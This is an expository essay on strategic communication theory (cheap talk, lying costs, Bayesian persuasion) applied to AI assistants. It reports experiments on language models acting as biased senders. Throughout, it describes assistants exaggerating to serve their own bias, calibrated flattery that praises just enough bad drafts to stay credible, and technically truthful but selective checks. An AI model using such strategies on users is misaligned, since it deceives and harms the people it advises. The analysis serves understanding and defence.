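The boundaries have to be in the right places, though. Let t_j be the boundary between two neighbouring intervals, and let a_j and a_{j+1} be the actions that follow the lower and the higher message. A sender whose state is exactly t_j must be indifferent between the two messages, since otherwise senders just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its ideal action must therefore lie halfway between the two actions:

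t_j + b = (a_j + a_{j+1}) / 2

The receiver knows only the interval, so she does best to choose its midpoint. Putting the midpoints into the equation gives

t_j + b = (t_{j−1} + 2t_j + t_{j+1}) / 4

and rearranging gives

t_{j+1} − t_j = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The assistant's advice gets vaguer as the sum rises, because it has a motive to claim large sums.

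The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals, the first of length ℓ₁, this means

Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N−1) = 1

Since ℓ₁ must be positive, N can be at most the largest whole number for which 2bN(N−1) is less than 1. Once b reaches 0.25, or $7,500 for the baker, N can only be 1 and the assistant can tell her nothing.

### What a $1,200 bias costs

With b = 0.04, N(N−1) must be below 12.5. Four intervals give 12 and five give 20, so the maximum is four. The first has length 0.01, and each of the others is 0.16 longer than the last:

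| Best sum for her | Length of interval | She invests |
|---|---|---|
| $0 to $300 | 0.01 | $150 |
| $300 to $5,400 | 0.17 | $2,850 |
| $5,400 to $15,300 | 0.33 | $10,350 |
| $15,300 to $30,000 | 0.49 | $22,650 |

If her best sum is exactly $5,400, the assistant wants her to invest $6,600, which is halfway between $2,850 and $10,350.

The message gives her 1.53 bits on average. Her average loss is 0.0132, compared with 0.0833 if she heard nothing and invested half her savings. Her typical error (the square root of the average squared error) falls from about $8,660 to about $3,450, which is still nearly three times the adviser's bias that causes it.

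This loss comes from the bias, not from a shortage of bits. The assistant could name her best sum to the cent in about 22 bits, and a longer reply wouldn't help. Even an assistant that could send only four different messages would leave her with a smaller loss if it shared her goal. It would divide the range into quarters, and her loss would be 0.0052.

The assistant loses too, by an average of 0.0148, which is her loss plus b². If she could rely on it to name the exact sum, its loss would be only 0.0016, so it would gain from a way to commit to telling the truth, which the next section discusses. Even letting the assistant invest her savings itself would be better for her than cheap talk, since it would overspend by $1,200 and her loss would be 0.0016. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) cites Wouter Dessein's proof that, in this example, handing over the decision beats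 cheap talk whenever cheap talk conveys any information.

An equilibrium in this example can have at most four intervals, but there are also equilibria with three, two or one. With one interval, the baker ignores the assistant, which then has no reason to say anything meaningful. Crawford and Sobel show that, under conditions this example meets, the equilibrium with the most intervals is the best for both sides, judged before the state is known.

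The limit restricts how helpful the assistant can be, but the assistant can still be honest. "Between $5,400 and $15,300" is true, the assistant believes it, and it misleads nobody. The limit applies only to an assistant that pursues the extra $1,200. If b = 0, the assistant can name the exact sum and she can believe it.

### Language models as the biased adviser

In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and four co-authors tested whether language models behave like this sender. They gave each model its own goal, the bias and the true state to six decimal places, and asked for a single message. The bias was 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.08 or 0.12. They used five prompts: a neutral one with only the rules, one with an instruction to maximise the model's own payoff, one with a statement that accurate and honest communication was important, and two with hints about the intervals.

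The team collected 39,569 messages from eight models. Four answered directly (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3.3), and four were reasoning models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3). The averages leave out Llama, which broke the required format in 16.4% of its replies.

To measure information, the team sorted the true states and the actions inferred from the messages into 20 bins each. They then divided the mutual information between the two by the entropy of the binned states. A score of 1 means that the message reveals the state to within a bin, and 0 means that it reveals nothing. Under the three prompts without hints, the scores were:

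| Bias | Most intervals possible | Score in equilibrium | Models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models revealed less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but they still revealed far more than the theory allows. They stated the true number plus their bias instead of using intervals. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of the stated numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. The models revealed almost the same amount of information under the prompts that stressed payoff and honesty.

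Such a message is fully informative without being truthful. If the baker's best sum is $12,000 and the assistant says $13,200, she can subtract the $1,200 she knows about and recover the exact figure. But $13,200 is still false as a statement of her best sum, and the assistant has been told so. (Many of the models' messages were bare numbers, and one could read a bare number as a recommended action instead. It would then be self-serving advice rather than a false statement.)

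In this game, an assistant that exaggerates helps its user more than one that sends the theory's vague but true messages, whether or not the user sees through the exaggeration. A baker who takes $13,200 literally invests $1,200 too much, for a loss of 0.0016, while a perfectly rational baker who hears only the true interval has an average loss of 0.0132.

### An error in reading the messages

A parsing error in the same study nearly led to the opposite conclusion about some of the models. The team's software read the first number in each message and fitted a straight line from that number to the state, which works when the messages are bare numbers. But one of the extra prompts told each model how many intervals the best equilibrium has, and this hint led models to write "Interval 7" in one message and "The state is in [0.51, 0.74]" in another. The software treated 7 and 0.51 as points on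 the same scale.

At a bias of 0.01, GPT-5.5 stated the exact seven-interval partition in 80% of its messages, but the software reported only two intervals and a score of 0.17. Using a separate rule for each type of message gave six intervals and a score of 0.54, close to the equilibrium's 0.53. The team also corrected an interval-counting formula that could never return more than two. Such errors are easy to make because, by the data processing inequality, a decoder can lose information in a message but can't add any. A low score may therefore reflect a poor decoder rather than a vague sender.

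To check this without a fitted decoder, the team searched the messages for stated intervals and compared them with the correct ones. After the hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave a correct interval in 84% to 99% of messages, depending on the bias, and GPT-5.5 in 65% to 80%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ranged from 20% to 64%. The four models without reasoning almost never gave a correct interval.

This doesn't prove that the reasoning models worked out the equilibrium themselves, since the formula is standard and probably in their training data. The other extra prompt gave a number of intervals that was two too high, for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash ignored the number and stated an interval from the true equilibrium in 9% to 35% of messages. No other model did so in more than 2%, so GPT-5.5 may have been fitting intervals to whatever number it was given.

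The models would not have gained by playing the equilibrium in any case. The simulated receiver learned what each model's messages meant, so it could subtract a constant exaggeration. Against such a receiver, a sender with a bias of 0.04 loses 0.0016 if it reveals everything and 0.0148 if it uses the four intervals. The hint raised the models' own losses in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether these models would stay informative when vagueness would reduce their losses, as Hasani Balyani's team acknowledge.

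The payoff doesn't explain the models' choice either, because the prompt did not describe how the receiver would interpret messages. Adding exactly the bias is the best strategy against a receiver who believes every number. *Direct Response and the Strategy Method in an Experimental Cheap Talk Game* (Minozzi and Woon, 2018) describes how this strategy fails against a receiver who expects the exaggeration. The receiver subtracts the bias, the sender adds more, and if the scale has a maximum, every claim eventually reaches it and conveys no information.

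### When lies have a price

The theory assumes that the sender loses nothing by reporting a false figure. In practice, the sender may face audits and fines, falsifying a report takes work, and some speakers dislike lying. Kartik adds a penalty to the same model. A sender who reports r when the state is ω loses k(r − ω)² in utility, where k sets how heavily lies are penalized.

For most states the sender's report then reveals the state exactly, and follows the rule

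r′(ω) = b / [k(r − ω)]

where r′(ω) is how fast the report rises with the state. The exaggeration r − ω is zero at the bottom of the scale and soon levels off near b/k. At that point the gain from seeming slightly higher equals the cost of a slightly bigger lie.

With k = 1, the baker's assistant is penalized as much for a lie as for an equal gap between her investment and the one it wants. It exaggerates by up to $1,200, and she subtracts the right amount. But it can't report more than $30,000, so it gives that figure whenever the best sum is above about $28,300, and she can't tell those cases apart. Her average loss is about 0.000014, roughly a thousandth of the loss under cheap talk. With k = 0.25, the exaggeration approaches $4,800 and the assistant starts reporting $30,000 at about $25,200, but her loss is still only 0.0003.

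The assistant is penalised for exaggerating and gains little from it, since the user mostly corrects for the exaggeration. It still can't stop, because she would subtract $1,200 from a true figure too. A modest penalty for lying therefore restores nearly all the information while leaving nearly every statement false. The statements approach the truth only as k becomes large and b/k shrinks towards zero.

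Lying costs also reverse the case for handing the decision to the adviser. Kartik finds that when the lying cost k is at least 0.25 and the bias is below 3/16, the receiver does better to listen to the adviser and decide for herself.

Credulous users have a similar effect. If a share q of users take every figure at face value, the sender behaves as if it faced a penalty for lying with k = q/(1 − q). If one user in five is credulous, k = 0.25. But this penalty is smallest when the sender reports the truth plus its bias, rather than the truth itself, because that is the figure it wants credulous users to act on.

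At the other extreme, suppose the assistant cannot lie but may be vague or silent. Economists have long known that the user can then learn everything the assistant knows, however large the bias. The baker treats any vague reply as if it meant the lowest figure consistent with it. If the assistant says "between $5,400 and $15,300", she invests $5,400, so an assistant that knows a higher figure prefers to state it. This works only if she knows that the assistant has an exact figure and is suspicious when it doesn't give one. A trusting user who hears the same range would invest something near the middle, and the assistant could withhold the exact figure.

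### Lies measured against a private yardstick

Kartik measures a lie by its distance from the truth, whereas Bertomeu (2026), in *Private Languages*, measures it by its distance from an *anchor* that only the sender sees, such as an analyst's own valuation model. The baker's assistant might have run a spreadsheet that the baker never sees, and find it hard to report a number far from the result.

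In Bertomeu's main worked example, the state follows a bell curve, the anchor is the state plus random noise, and the cost is c/2 times the squared distance between report and anchor. Take a state with variance 1 and noise with standard deviation 0.5. A receiver who saw the anchor itself would be left with a variance of 0.2. With a sender whose bias is 0.25, his formulas give:

| Cost c | Variance left for the receiver | Average exaggeration | Sender's average reporting cost |
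|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.4 times the bias | 0.03 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 10 times the bias | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.00002 | 100 times the bias | 3.1 |

Surprisingly, the receiver learns more as the cost of departing from the anchor falls. The sender passes on less of the anchor's noise, and the receiver can subtract the average exaggeration because she knows the bias. But the sender ends up worse off because it exaggerates more, and in the last row it would do better if nobody listened to it. At zero cost, the anchor no longer matters, and the sender again reveals only which interval the truth lies in.

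The result for tiny lying costs depends on the scale having no upper limit. An exaggeration 100 times the baker's $1,200 would be $120,000, which makes no sense as advice on how to spend $30,000. Kartik finds that on a bounded scale with a very small lying cost, most senders make the highest claim, and the receiver learns about as little as in cheap talk. Bertomeu also assumes that the receiver's action rises smoothly with the report, which rules out the jumps between intervals.

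Bertomeu finds that when the bias is small enough, both sides do better with plain cheap talk than with a verbal label plus an anchored number. The cheap-talk intervals are already narrow, and adding the number widens them.

### People also reveal more than they should

Human senders depart from the theory in the same direction as the models. Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, had students at UCLA play a version in which the state was 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and the receiver chose a whole number from 1 to 9. The sender wanted a number higher than the state by an amount that both players knew. The table compares theory with results, using correlations and the receivers' average points:

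| Sender's bias | State and message: theory → actual | State and action: theory → actual | Receiver's points: theory → actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 → 0.92 | 1.00 → 0.88 | 110.0 → 101.8 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 → 0.90 | 0.87 → 0.83 | 95.4 → 93.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.71 → 0.62 | 87.4 → 83.7 |
| 4 | 0.00 → 0.39 | 0.00 → 0.21 | 71.6 → 65.8 |

Except at the smallest bias, where theory predicts complete honesty, the messages carried more information than the theory allows, but this didn't help the receivers. At a bias of 4, they trusted the messages too much and earned 65.8 points, when they could have expected 71.6 by ignoring every message and choosing 5. The senders earned 7.4 points more than predicted. More informative messages went along with worse decisions, so even a correct measure of the information in an assistant's answers would not show whether its users are better off.

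Cai and Wang explain this by a mix of players. Some senders told the truth while others named the action they wanted the receiver to take, and some receivers believed the message while others subtracted the bias. Receivers who believed an exaggerated message chose too high a number, and those who subtracted the bias from a truthful message chose too low a number. The players did not clearly improve over 31 rounds. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) cites other experiments in which receivers trusted messages too much even though they knew the sender's incentives.

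Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. Strategic Thinking*, tested whether people simply dislike lying, which would make Kartik's model the right one. In their game, a sender sees a colour, blue or green, and sends the receiver a message about it. If the colour is blue, both players gain most from the same action, but if it is green, the sender would rather the receiver thought it was blue. In equilibrium the receiver ignores the message and takes a safe option. Students played each role in teams of two, and the experimenters recorded the opinions teammates exchanged about how to play.

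Senders again told the truth more often than the theory predicts, but the vast majority of truthful messages were the best choice given what the senders expected receivers to do. For instance, a sender who sees green and expects disbelief does best to say "green". The students also did a separate task in which they reported to the experimenter, with no opponent, and their truthfulness there predicted little about their honesty in the game. So at least in this game, mistaken expectations explain the extra information better than a distaste for lying.

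### Unknown biases and repeated advice

The baker could subtract $1,200 because she knew the commission. Suppose instead that the bias is equally likely to be zero or $2,400, and the assistant states the truth plus its bias, as the language models did. Her best correction is still to subtract $1,200, but her estimate is now always $1,200 too high or too low. Her loss is 0.0016, still far below the 0.0132 of the interval equilibrium. This comparison holds only while the assistant exaggerates by the amount of its bias, and a lapse is harder for her to notice when she doesn't know the bias.

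The model also assumes a single exchange. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites earlier work in which a sender gains credibility from a record of reliable behaviour, a longer conversation or repeated dealings. A baker who asks for advice every month can check the assistant's figures from last month against her accounts. This check encourages the assistant to be honest only if the accounts show what the right figures were, and if the assistant, or the company that trains it, has an interest in her coming back.

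Repetition can also make matters worse. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with privately known preferences advised the same receiver at the same time. The senders revealed more than the theory predicts and consistently exaggerated. Over time, the exaggeration grew and communication broke down.

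## Bayesian persuasion: what an assistant can hide when its policy is fixed in advance

The baker's assistant would gain if it could commit to a rule for what to tell her before it learned her best sum. As long as she understands the rule, its average loss is her average loss plus the square of its bias. It can't change its bias, so the rule that minimizes her loss also minimizes its own. That rule is to tell her everything, which reduces her average loss from 0.0132 to zero.

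Commitment doesn't always help the user this much. The baker's assistant wants her to invest a little more than she wants to, but it still wants her to invest more when the truth is higher. An assistant that wants the same action whatever the truth is will commit to a much less useful rule. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows how to find the best rule for any such assistant.

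### Praising six drafts in ten

Suppose a user writes articles and asks an assistant whether each draft is good enough to submit to a magazine. Three drafts in ten are good. She gains 1 if she submits a good draft, loses 1 if she submits a bad one, and gains nothing if she doesn't submit. She therefore submits when the draft has at least a 0.5 chance of being good. The assistant can tell good drafts from bad and scores a point whenever she submits, perhaps because its developer treats a submission as a sign of a satisfied user.

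The table shows what happens to 1,000 drafts if she knows the assistant's policy:

| The assistant praises | Good drafts praised | Bad drafts praised | Chance that a praised draft is good | Drafts submitted | Her gain per draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every draft | 300 | 700 | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| Only the good ones | 300 | 0 | 100% | 300 | 0.3 |
| Every good one and 3/7 of the bad | 300 | 300 | 50% | 600 | 0 |
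| Every good one and 4/7 of the bad | 300 | 400 | 43% | 0 | 0 |

The assistant does best with the third policy, which is to praise as many bad drafts as it can while keeping its praise just credible enough for the user to act on. The user submits 600 drafts although she knows that only 300 of them are good. Her 300 gains and 300 losses cancel out, so she would do equally well if she never asked the assistant.

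Kamenica and Gentzkow's own example has the same numbers. A prosecutor wants convictions, and 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. By choosing the best investigation, the prosecutor gets convictions in 60% of cases, even though the judge knows the prosecutor designed it to get convictions.

A user who is more eager to submit learns less from the assistant's verdicts. If she were willing to submit at a chance of 0.4, the assistant could praise 75% of drafts, and the information in its verdicts would fall from 0.28 bits per draft to 0.15. Kamenica and Gentzkow find more generally that bringing the two sides' preferences closer can reduce communication.

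### Beliefs that average to the prior

The general method starts from the user's beliefs instead of the assistant's messages. Let μ be her probability that a draft is good after she hears the verdict, μ₀ her prior, and τ(μ) how often each belief arises. Bayes' rule requires

Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀

Under the praise-maximising policy, she believes 0.5 after praise, which happens 60% of the time, and 0 otherwise. Her average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, the same as her prior. This holds for every policy, so if one message raises her belief, another must lower it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that this is the only restriction, so for any set of beliefs that averages to the prior, some policy produces it.

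Now let v(μ) be the assistant's payoff when she holds the belief μ. Here v is 0 below 0.5 and 1 from there up, so its graph is a single step. The *concave envelope* V is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below v. One can picture it as a string stretched tightly over the graph. For the drafts it rises in a straight line from 0 at μ = 0 to 1 at μ = 0.5, then stays flat:

V(μ) = 2μ for μ ≤ 0.5, and V(μ) = 1 for μ > 0.5

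The most the assistant can get is the height of the envelope at the prior, V(0.3) = 0.6. The best policy produces the beliefs 0 and 0.5, where the string touches the graph on either side of the prior. A sender does best to reveal everything if v is convex, as with the baker's assistant, and to reveal nothing if v is concave.

The assistant has to fit this policy closely to the user. Suppose half of all users submit a draft when their confidence in it reaches 0.5, and the other half, who lose more from a rejection, submit only at 0.6. The assistant can't tell them apart. If its praise raises confidence only to 0.5, half of the users act on it, so 30% of all drafts are submitted. If its praise raises confidence to 0.6, it can praise only 50% of drafts, but everyone submits those. It therefore chooses the more accurate policy, and the less demanding users now gain 0.1 per draft.

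Outside advice also limits the assistant. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Side Information at the Decoder*, point out that a receiver's own information has two opposite effects on the sender. It widens the range of beliefs the sender can produce, but it also makes the receiver take some actions the sender doesn't want. Suppose the user has a friend who judges drafts correctly 80% of the time and whose opinion the assistant never sees. If the friend's errors are independent of what the assistant says, the assistant's best policy gets the user to submit 43% of drafts, down from 60% without the friend. The user gains 0.1 per draft, the same as she would from the friend's advice alone.

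### The same result without a lie

The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example never lies. The law requires a full report of the investigation, so the prosecutor can choose only what to investigate. An assistant could do the same. Suppose 30% of a user's drafts are good. The assistant might run a check that passes every good draft and three in seven bad ones, for instance by looking at style and structure but not at whether the argument holds. It could then truthfully tell the user that half the drafts that pass are good. She would submit 60% of her drafts and gain nothing from the check.

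This report is not deceptive under the test of misinformation in expectation, by which a speaker deceives if it expects to leave the listener more surprised by the truth. An assistant that has only run the check gives the draft a 50% chance of being good, so it expects that moving the user from 30% to 50% will reduce her average surprise from 1.13 bits to 1. An assistant that knows the draft is bad and praises it anyway raises her surprise from 0.51 bits to 1 and so deceives her, even though both assistants have the same effect on her submissions.

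So a ban on deception would not make this assistant helpful, because the assistant would still have no reason to look further. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that under the best policy the sender never gains by gathering more information, whatever the first result. This is harder to apply to language models, because a model that has read the whole draft may already be able to detect that the argument fails. It can't honestly report an even chance that the argument holds when its own estimate is much lower.

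### Whether training is a commitment

*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitment assumption into three parts: the sender chooses a rule before the game starts, honestly tells the receiver the rule, and then follows it.

There is a good case that training largely commits an assistant to a policy. A developer fixes a model's weights before the user pastes in her draft, and the model samples every answer from the distribution those weights define. The same weights serve millions of people, so an outsider can measure how often the model praises bad work. In that respect, an assistant resembles the senders that Kamenica and Gentzkow consider realistic, such as a school with a fixed grading policy or a drug company that must register a trial before enrolling anyone.

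Unlike the receiver in Bayesian persuasion, the user isn't told the policy. She can't read it from the weights, and the developer can change them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT more flattering before users had any way of knowing. Suppose our user believes that the assistant praises 3/7 of bad drafts, but after an update it praises 4/7. If she keeps submitting whatever it praises, she now loses 0.1 per draft on average, or 0.4 if it praises everything. She could eventually detect the smaller change from her own results, because 43% of her submissions would succeed instead of 50%, but she would need several hundred submissions to be reasonably sure.

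Training may also produce a fixed policy that differs from the one a sender with commitment would choose. A sender with commitment holds back some praise because more of it would make all of its praise less credible. A training method that scores answers one at a time, using raters or simulated users who do not adjust to the policy, does not account for this loss of credibility. Praise for a bad draft then scores higher than criticism, so training pushes the model towards praising everything.

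If the user understands what such an assistant is doing, they are back in cheap talk, where it can't influence her, so she submits nothing and neither side gains. Her beliefs across the possible messages average 0.3, so at least one message must leave her unwilling to submit. If any other message persuaded her, the assistant would send that message for every draft, and it would no longer persuade her.

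Persuasion with commitment is therefore a fair model of an assistant whose behaviour the user knows, as when a company tests a model before buying it. For most individual users, at least one part of the assumption fails. The 60% is still useful as an upper bound, because Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other form of communication gives the sender more. But their bound covers only receivers who understand how the sender behaves, and a user who believes all praise submits 100% of her drafts.

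### Bits and value

The user's uncertainty about a draft is 0.881 bits before she hears the verdict. It rises to 1 bit after praise, because the odds are then even, and falls to zero after criticism. On average 0.6 bits remain, so the praise-maximising policy gives her 0.281 bits, nearly a third of her initial uncertainty. This information has no value to her because it never leads to a better decision than keeping every draft.

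Verdicts can carry fewer bits and still be worth more. Suppose another assistant praises a third of the good drafts and none of the bad ones. Its verdicts carry only 0.19 bits, but she can submit the praised drafts with confidence, and she gains 0.1 per draft.

This doesn't make the second assistant better for everyone. Consider a bolder user, who gains 4 from a good submission and loses 1 from a bad one. She submits at any chance of 0.2 or above, and without advice she submits everything. The table shows how much each policy adds to what the two users would get alone:

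| The assistant praises | Bits per draft | Added for the cautious user | Added for the bold user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every good draft and 3/7 of the bad | 0.28 | 0 | 0.4 |
| One good draft in three, no bad ones | 0.19 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Every good draft, no bad ones | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The flatterer helps the bold user because its criticism is always right and prevents 40% of her submissions. The sparing assistant doesn't help her because a draft it doesn't praise still has a 22% chance of being good.

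One source of information, B, is a *garbling* of another, A, if someone who sees only A's messages could produce B's by altering them at random. The statistician David Blackwell proved that A is at least as useful as B to every decision-maker, whatever their payoffs, exactly when B is a garbling of A. The flatterer's verdicts are a garbling of the full truth, because one could produce them by changing three in seven "bad" verdicts to "good". Neither the flatterer nor the sparing assistant is a garbling of the other, which is why the two users disagree about them.

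By the data processing inequality, a garbling never carries more bits than its source. But a source with more bits than another is not necessarily better for everyone, or for any particular user. Blackwell's ordering is therefore the safer test of whether one assistant is more informative than another, although it often cannot rank them.

The number of bits an assistant conveys limits how much the user can gain. The cautious user's gain is 0.3 minus the share of drafts on which she makes the wrong choice. The rate-distortion function is h(0.3) − h(D), where D is her error rate and h is the binary entropy function. With 0.28 bits per draft, her error rate can't fall below 14.6%, so she can't gain more than about 0.15. The same number of bits doesn't guarantee her any gain, as the flatterer shows.

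### A narrow channel restrains the flatterer

So far the assistant has had room to say whatever it likes. Le Treust and Tomala (2019), in *Persuasion with limited communication capacity*, gave the sender many identical cases and a channel that can carry only c bits per case. They proved that the sender's average payoff is at most

V(μ₀,c) = max Σ τ(μ) v(μ), subject to Σ τ(μ) μ = μ₀ and H(μ₀) − Σ τ(μ) H(μ) ≤ c

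The new condition limits the mutual information between the state and what the receiver hears. The sender can come as close to the bound as it likes by coding many cases together.

For the drafts, the best policy still leaves the user at 0.5 after praise. After criticism it leaves her at some probability p, which may now be above zero. If λ is the share of drafts praised, the two conditions become

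0.5λ + (1 − λ)p = 0.3 and λ + (1 − λ)h(p) = 0.881 − c

With c = 0.1 the solution is λ = 0.42 and p = 0.155. The assistant praises 70% of the good drafts and 30% of the bad ones. The last column below shows the most the user could gain from the same number of bits if the assistant shared her goal:

| Capacity per draft | Share praised by the flatterer | Her gain from the flatterer | Her greatest possible gain |
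|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | none that she acts on | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 bits | 42% | 0 | 0.07 |
| 0.28 bits | 60% | 0 | 0.15 |
| 0.88 bits | 60% | 0 | 0.3 |

A narrow channel restrains the flatterer, because even misleading praise must carry some information to be credible. But the user submits fewer good drafts as well as fewer bad ones, so her gain is still zero. The flatterer leaves any capacity above 0.28 bits unused, whereas an assistant that shared her goals could use all of it.

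Le Treust and Tomala describe the limit's effect with a *shadow price*, the rate at which the sender's payoff rises with capacity. At 0.1 bits the shadow price is about 2.1 per bit, so another hundredth of a bit lets the assistant praise about two more drafts in a hundred. It is about 8 when capacity is close to zero and falls to zero at 0.28 bits. An assistant with unlimited capacity would also choose the 42% policy if each bit it used lowered its payoff by 2.1 points. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2013) study penalties of this kind, proportional to the expected reduction in uncertainty, and show that the concave-envelope method still works.

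When messages are limited, a sender can gain a lot by coding cases together. In one of Le Treust and Tomala's examples, a firm presents projects, half of them good, to investors who approve a project only if it is at least 7/8 likely to be good. With one yes/no message per project, the firm can get 4/7 (0.571) of them approved. With one message for every two projects, it gets 2/7 (0.286) approved if it reports on only half of the projects, and 1/3 (0.333) if it gives one joint verdict on each pair. By coding over long lists of projects, it can approach 0.519.

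An assistant that reviews a single draft can't use such codes. Suppose the user mistakes praise for criticism, or criticism for praise, 32% of the time, which also reduces capacity to 0.1 bits. Even if the assistant praises only good drafts, hearing praise leaves her just 48% sure that the draft is good, so she submits nothing. The 42% therefore applies only to long series of drafts. It also requires a channel with far less capacity than a chatbot's reply, although the reader's attention might be that limited.

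A short list of permitted answers, such as star ratings, imposes a different limit, since each answer can be perfectly precise. Aybas and Turkel (2026) prove in *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* that adding one answer to a list of k can raise the sender's payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times its current level. Adding a sixth star to a five-star scale, for example, can raise the sender's payoff by at most 50%. The drafts example has two states and two actions, so two answers are enough.

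### When the assistant's aim changes from case to case

The baker knew her assistant's bias, and the writer knew that hers always wanted her to submit. But an assistant's aim may also vary from draft to draft, depending on how much encouragement the user seems to need. *Information-Theoretic Approach to Strategic Communication as a Hierarchical Game* (Akyol, Langbort and Başar, 2017) combines such a varying aim with a limit on the number of bits sent. In its version of rate-distortion theory, the sender and the receiver measure distortion differently.

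Let X be the quality of a draft compared with the user's average, and let θ be how much better or worse than the truth the assistant wants it to seem. The user ends up with an estimate X̂, and the two penalties are

user: (X̂ − X)², assistant: (X̂ − X − θ)²

X and θ follow independent bell curves with a mean of zero. The variance of X is 1 and that of θ is r. The user knows all this and the assistant's rule, but not the value of θ for a particular draft. The assistant's best rule is to send a mixture of the truth and its private aim:

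Y = X + αθ, where α = (√(1 + 4r) − 1) / 2r

If θ varies as much as quality does, r is 1 and α is about 0.62. The assistant wants her to believe X + θ, but it doesn't send X + θ because she discounts a message more heavily when it contains more of the private aim. Sending X + θ would give the assistant an average penalty of 0.5, and sending the truth, X, would give it 1. Sending X + 0.62θ lowers the penalty to 0.38. She multiplies that message by 0.72 to get her best estimate of X.

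If the message can carry only a limited number of bits, the assistant compresses the same mixture. For r = 1 the average penalties are:

| Bits per draft | User's penalty if the goals are the same | User's penalty with the private aim | Assistant's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| no limit | 0 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The second column is the ordinary rate-distortion trade-off, and longer answers can bring it as close to zero as one likes. The third column stops at 0.28, and that remainder comes entirely from the conflict of goals. A longer answer is more precise but no less slanted, since α does not depend on the number of bits. (This changes if the user has information of her own. The weight on the private aim then does depend on the rate.)

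The user is worse off here because the assistant's aim varies without her knowledge. If θ were the same for every draft, she could subtract it, however large it was. As r grows, the assistant reduces α, and her penalty never rises above half of her original uncertainty. The penalty also depends on how the aim relates to the truth. If the assistant always wants to exaggerate a draft's quality or faults in proportion, its message reveals the quality exactly, whereas if it wants every draft to seem average, its message reveals nothing about quality.

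If the assistant presents Y as its estimate of the draft's quality, nearly every estimate is false and the assistant knows it. Akyol and colleagues are therefore generous when they suggest that the sender "never flat out lies" because α is always below 1. Knowing the rule protects the user, whose average penalty is then 0.28, compared with 0.38 for a user who takes the number literally.

### Who fixes a rule first

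Le Treust and Tomala (2020), in *Point-to-Point Strategic Communication*, compare four arrangements between a sender and a receiver: they cooperate, the sender commits first, the receiver commits first, or nobody commits. Channel capacity limits mutual information in all four, but the incentives differ. The table applies the last three to the drafts and to the baker, and adds a stronger kind of commitment by the user:

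| Who commits | Drafts submitted | Writer's gain per draft | Baker's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 0 | 0.0132 |
| The assistant, to a policy | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| The user, to a response to each message | 0% | 0 | 0.0015 |
| The user, to a standard for the assistant's policy | 30% | 0.3 | 0 |

If the user commits only to how she will respond to each message, she can't get useful advice about her drafts. The assistant would always send whichever message leads to a submission, so she does best never to submit. The baker does better because her assistant's objective depends on the truth. She can promise to invest whatever amount it recommends, up to $28,800, which leads to overspending by $1,200 in most cases.

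The writer gains much more if she can observe the policy and make her response depend on it. She might announce that she will ignore the assistant unless at least 90% of the drafts it praises are good. It can then praise at most a third of her drafts, and she gains 0.27 per draft. If she insists on 100%, she gains the full 0.3. She loses nothing by ignoring the assistant, because the praise-maximising policy was worthless to her, but the assistant would lose its whole payoff.

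Lin and colleagues use this kind of reasoning to separate two advantages the sender has in ordinary persuasion, knowing the state and making the first offer. They compare ordinary persuasion to an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or refuse. A proposer facing a purely self-interested responder can keep nearly all the money, and the flatterer likewise keeps the whole benefit of its advice. If the receiver can also make demands, the sender loses much of its advantage.

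A single chatbot user can hardly make such demands, because she can't observe the policy and the developer won't change it for her. A large customer or a regulator that tests models and publishes a required standard is in a better position. The result depends on the tests measuring how the assistant behaves with real users, since the standard applies only to the policy the tests reveal.

### Language models in persuasion games

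Lin and colleagues tested whether language models would reach the outcomes that this bargaining view predicts. They first gave five models 62 bargaining and persuasion tasks with known solutions. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 came close, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85 between their answers and the theory, compared with 0.28 to 0.49 for the three chat models. They then used the two reasoning models on repeated persuasion games, which have no agreed solution.

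A player could get at most 0.67 in these games. When o3 played both sides and the same side always made the proposal, the proposer got 0.66. When the two sides took turns, the final proposer got 0.49 on average. In ordinary bargaining games with the same payoffs, the corresponding figures were 0.67 and 0.40. This fits the claim that much of the sender's power comes from moving first, but there were only 12 runs of each game. The prompts also told the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment shows how well they solve such games, not how they treat users.

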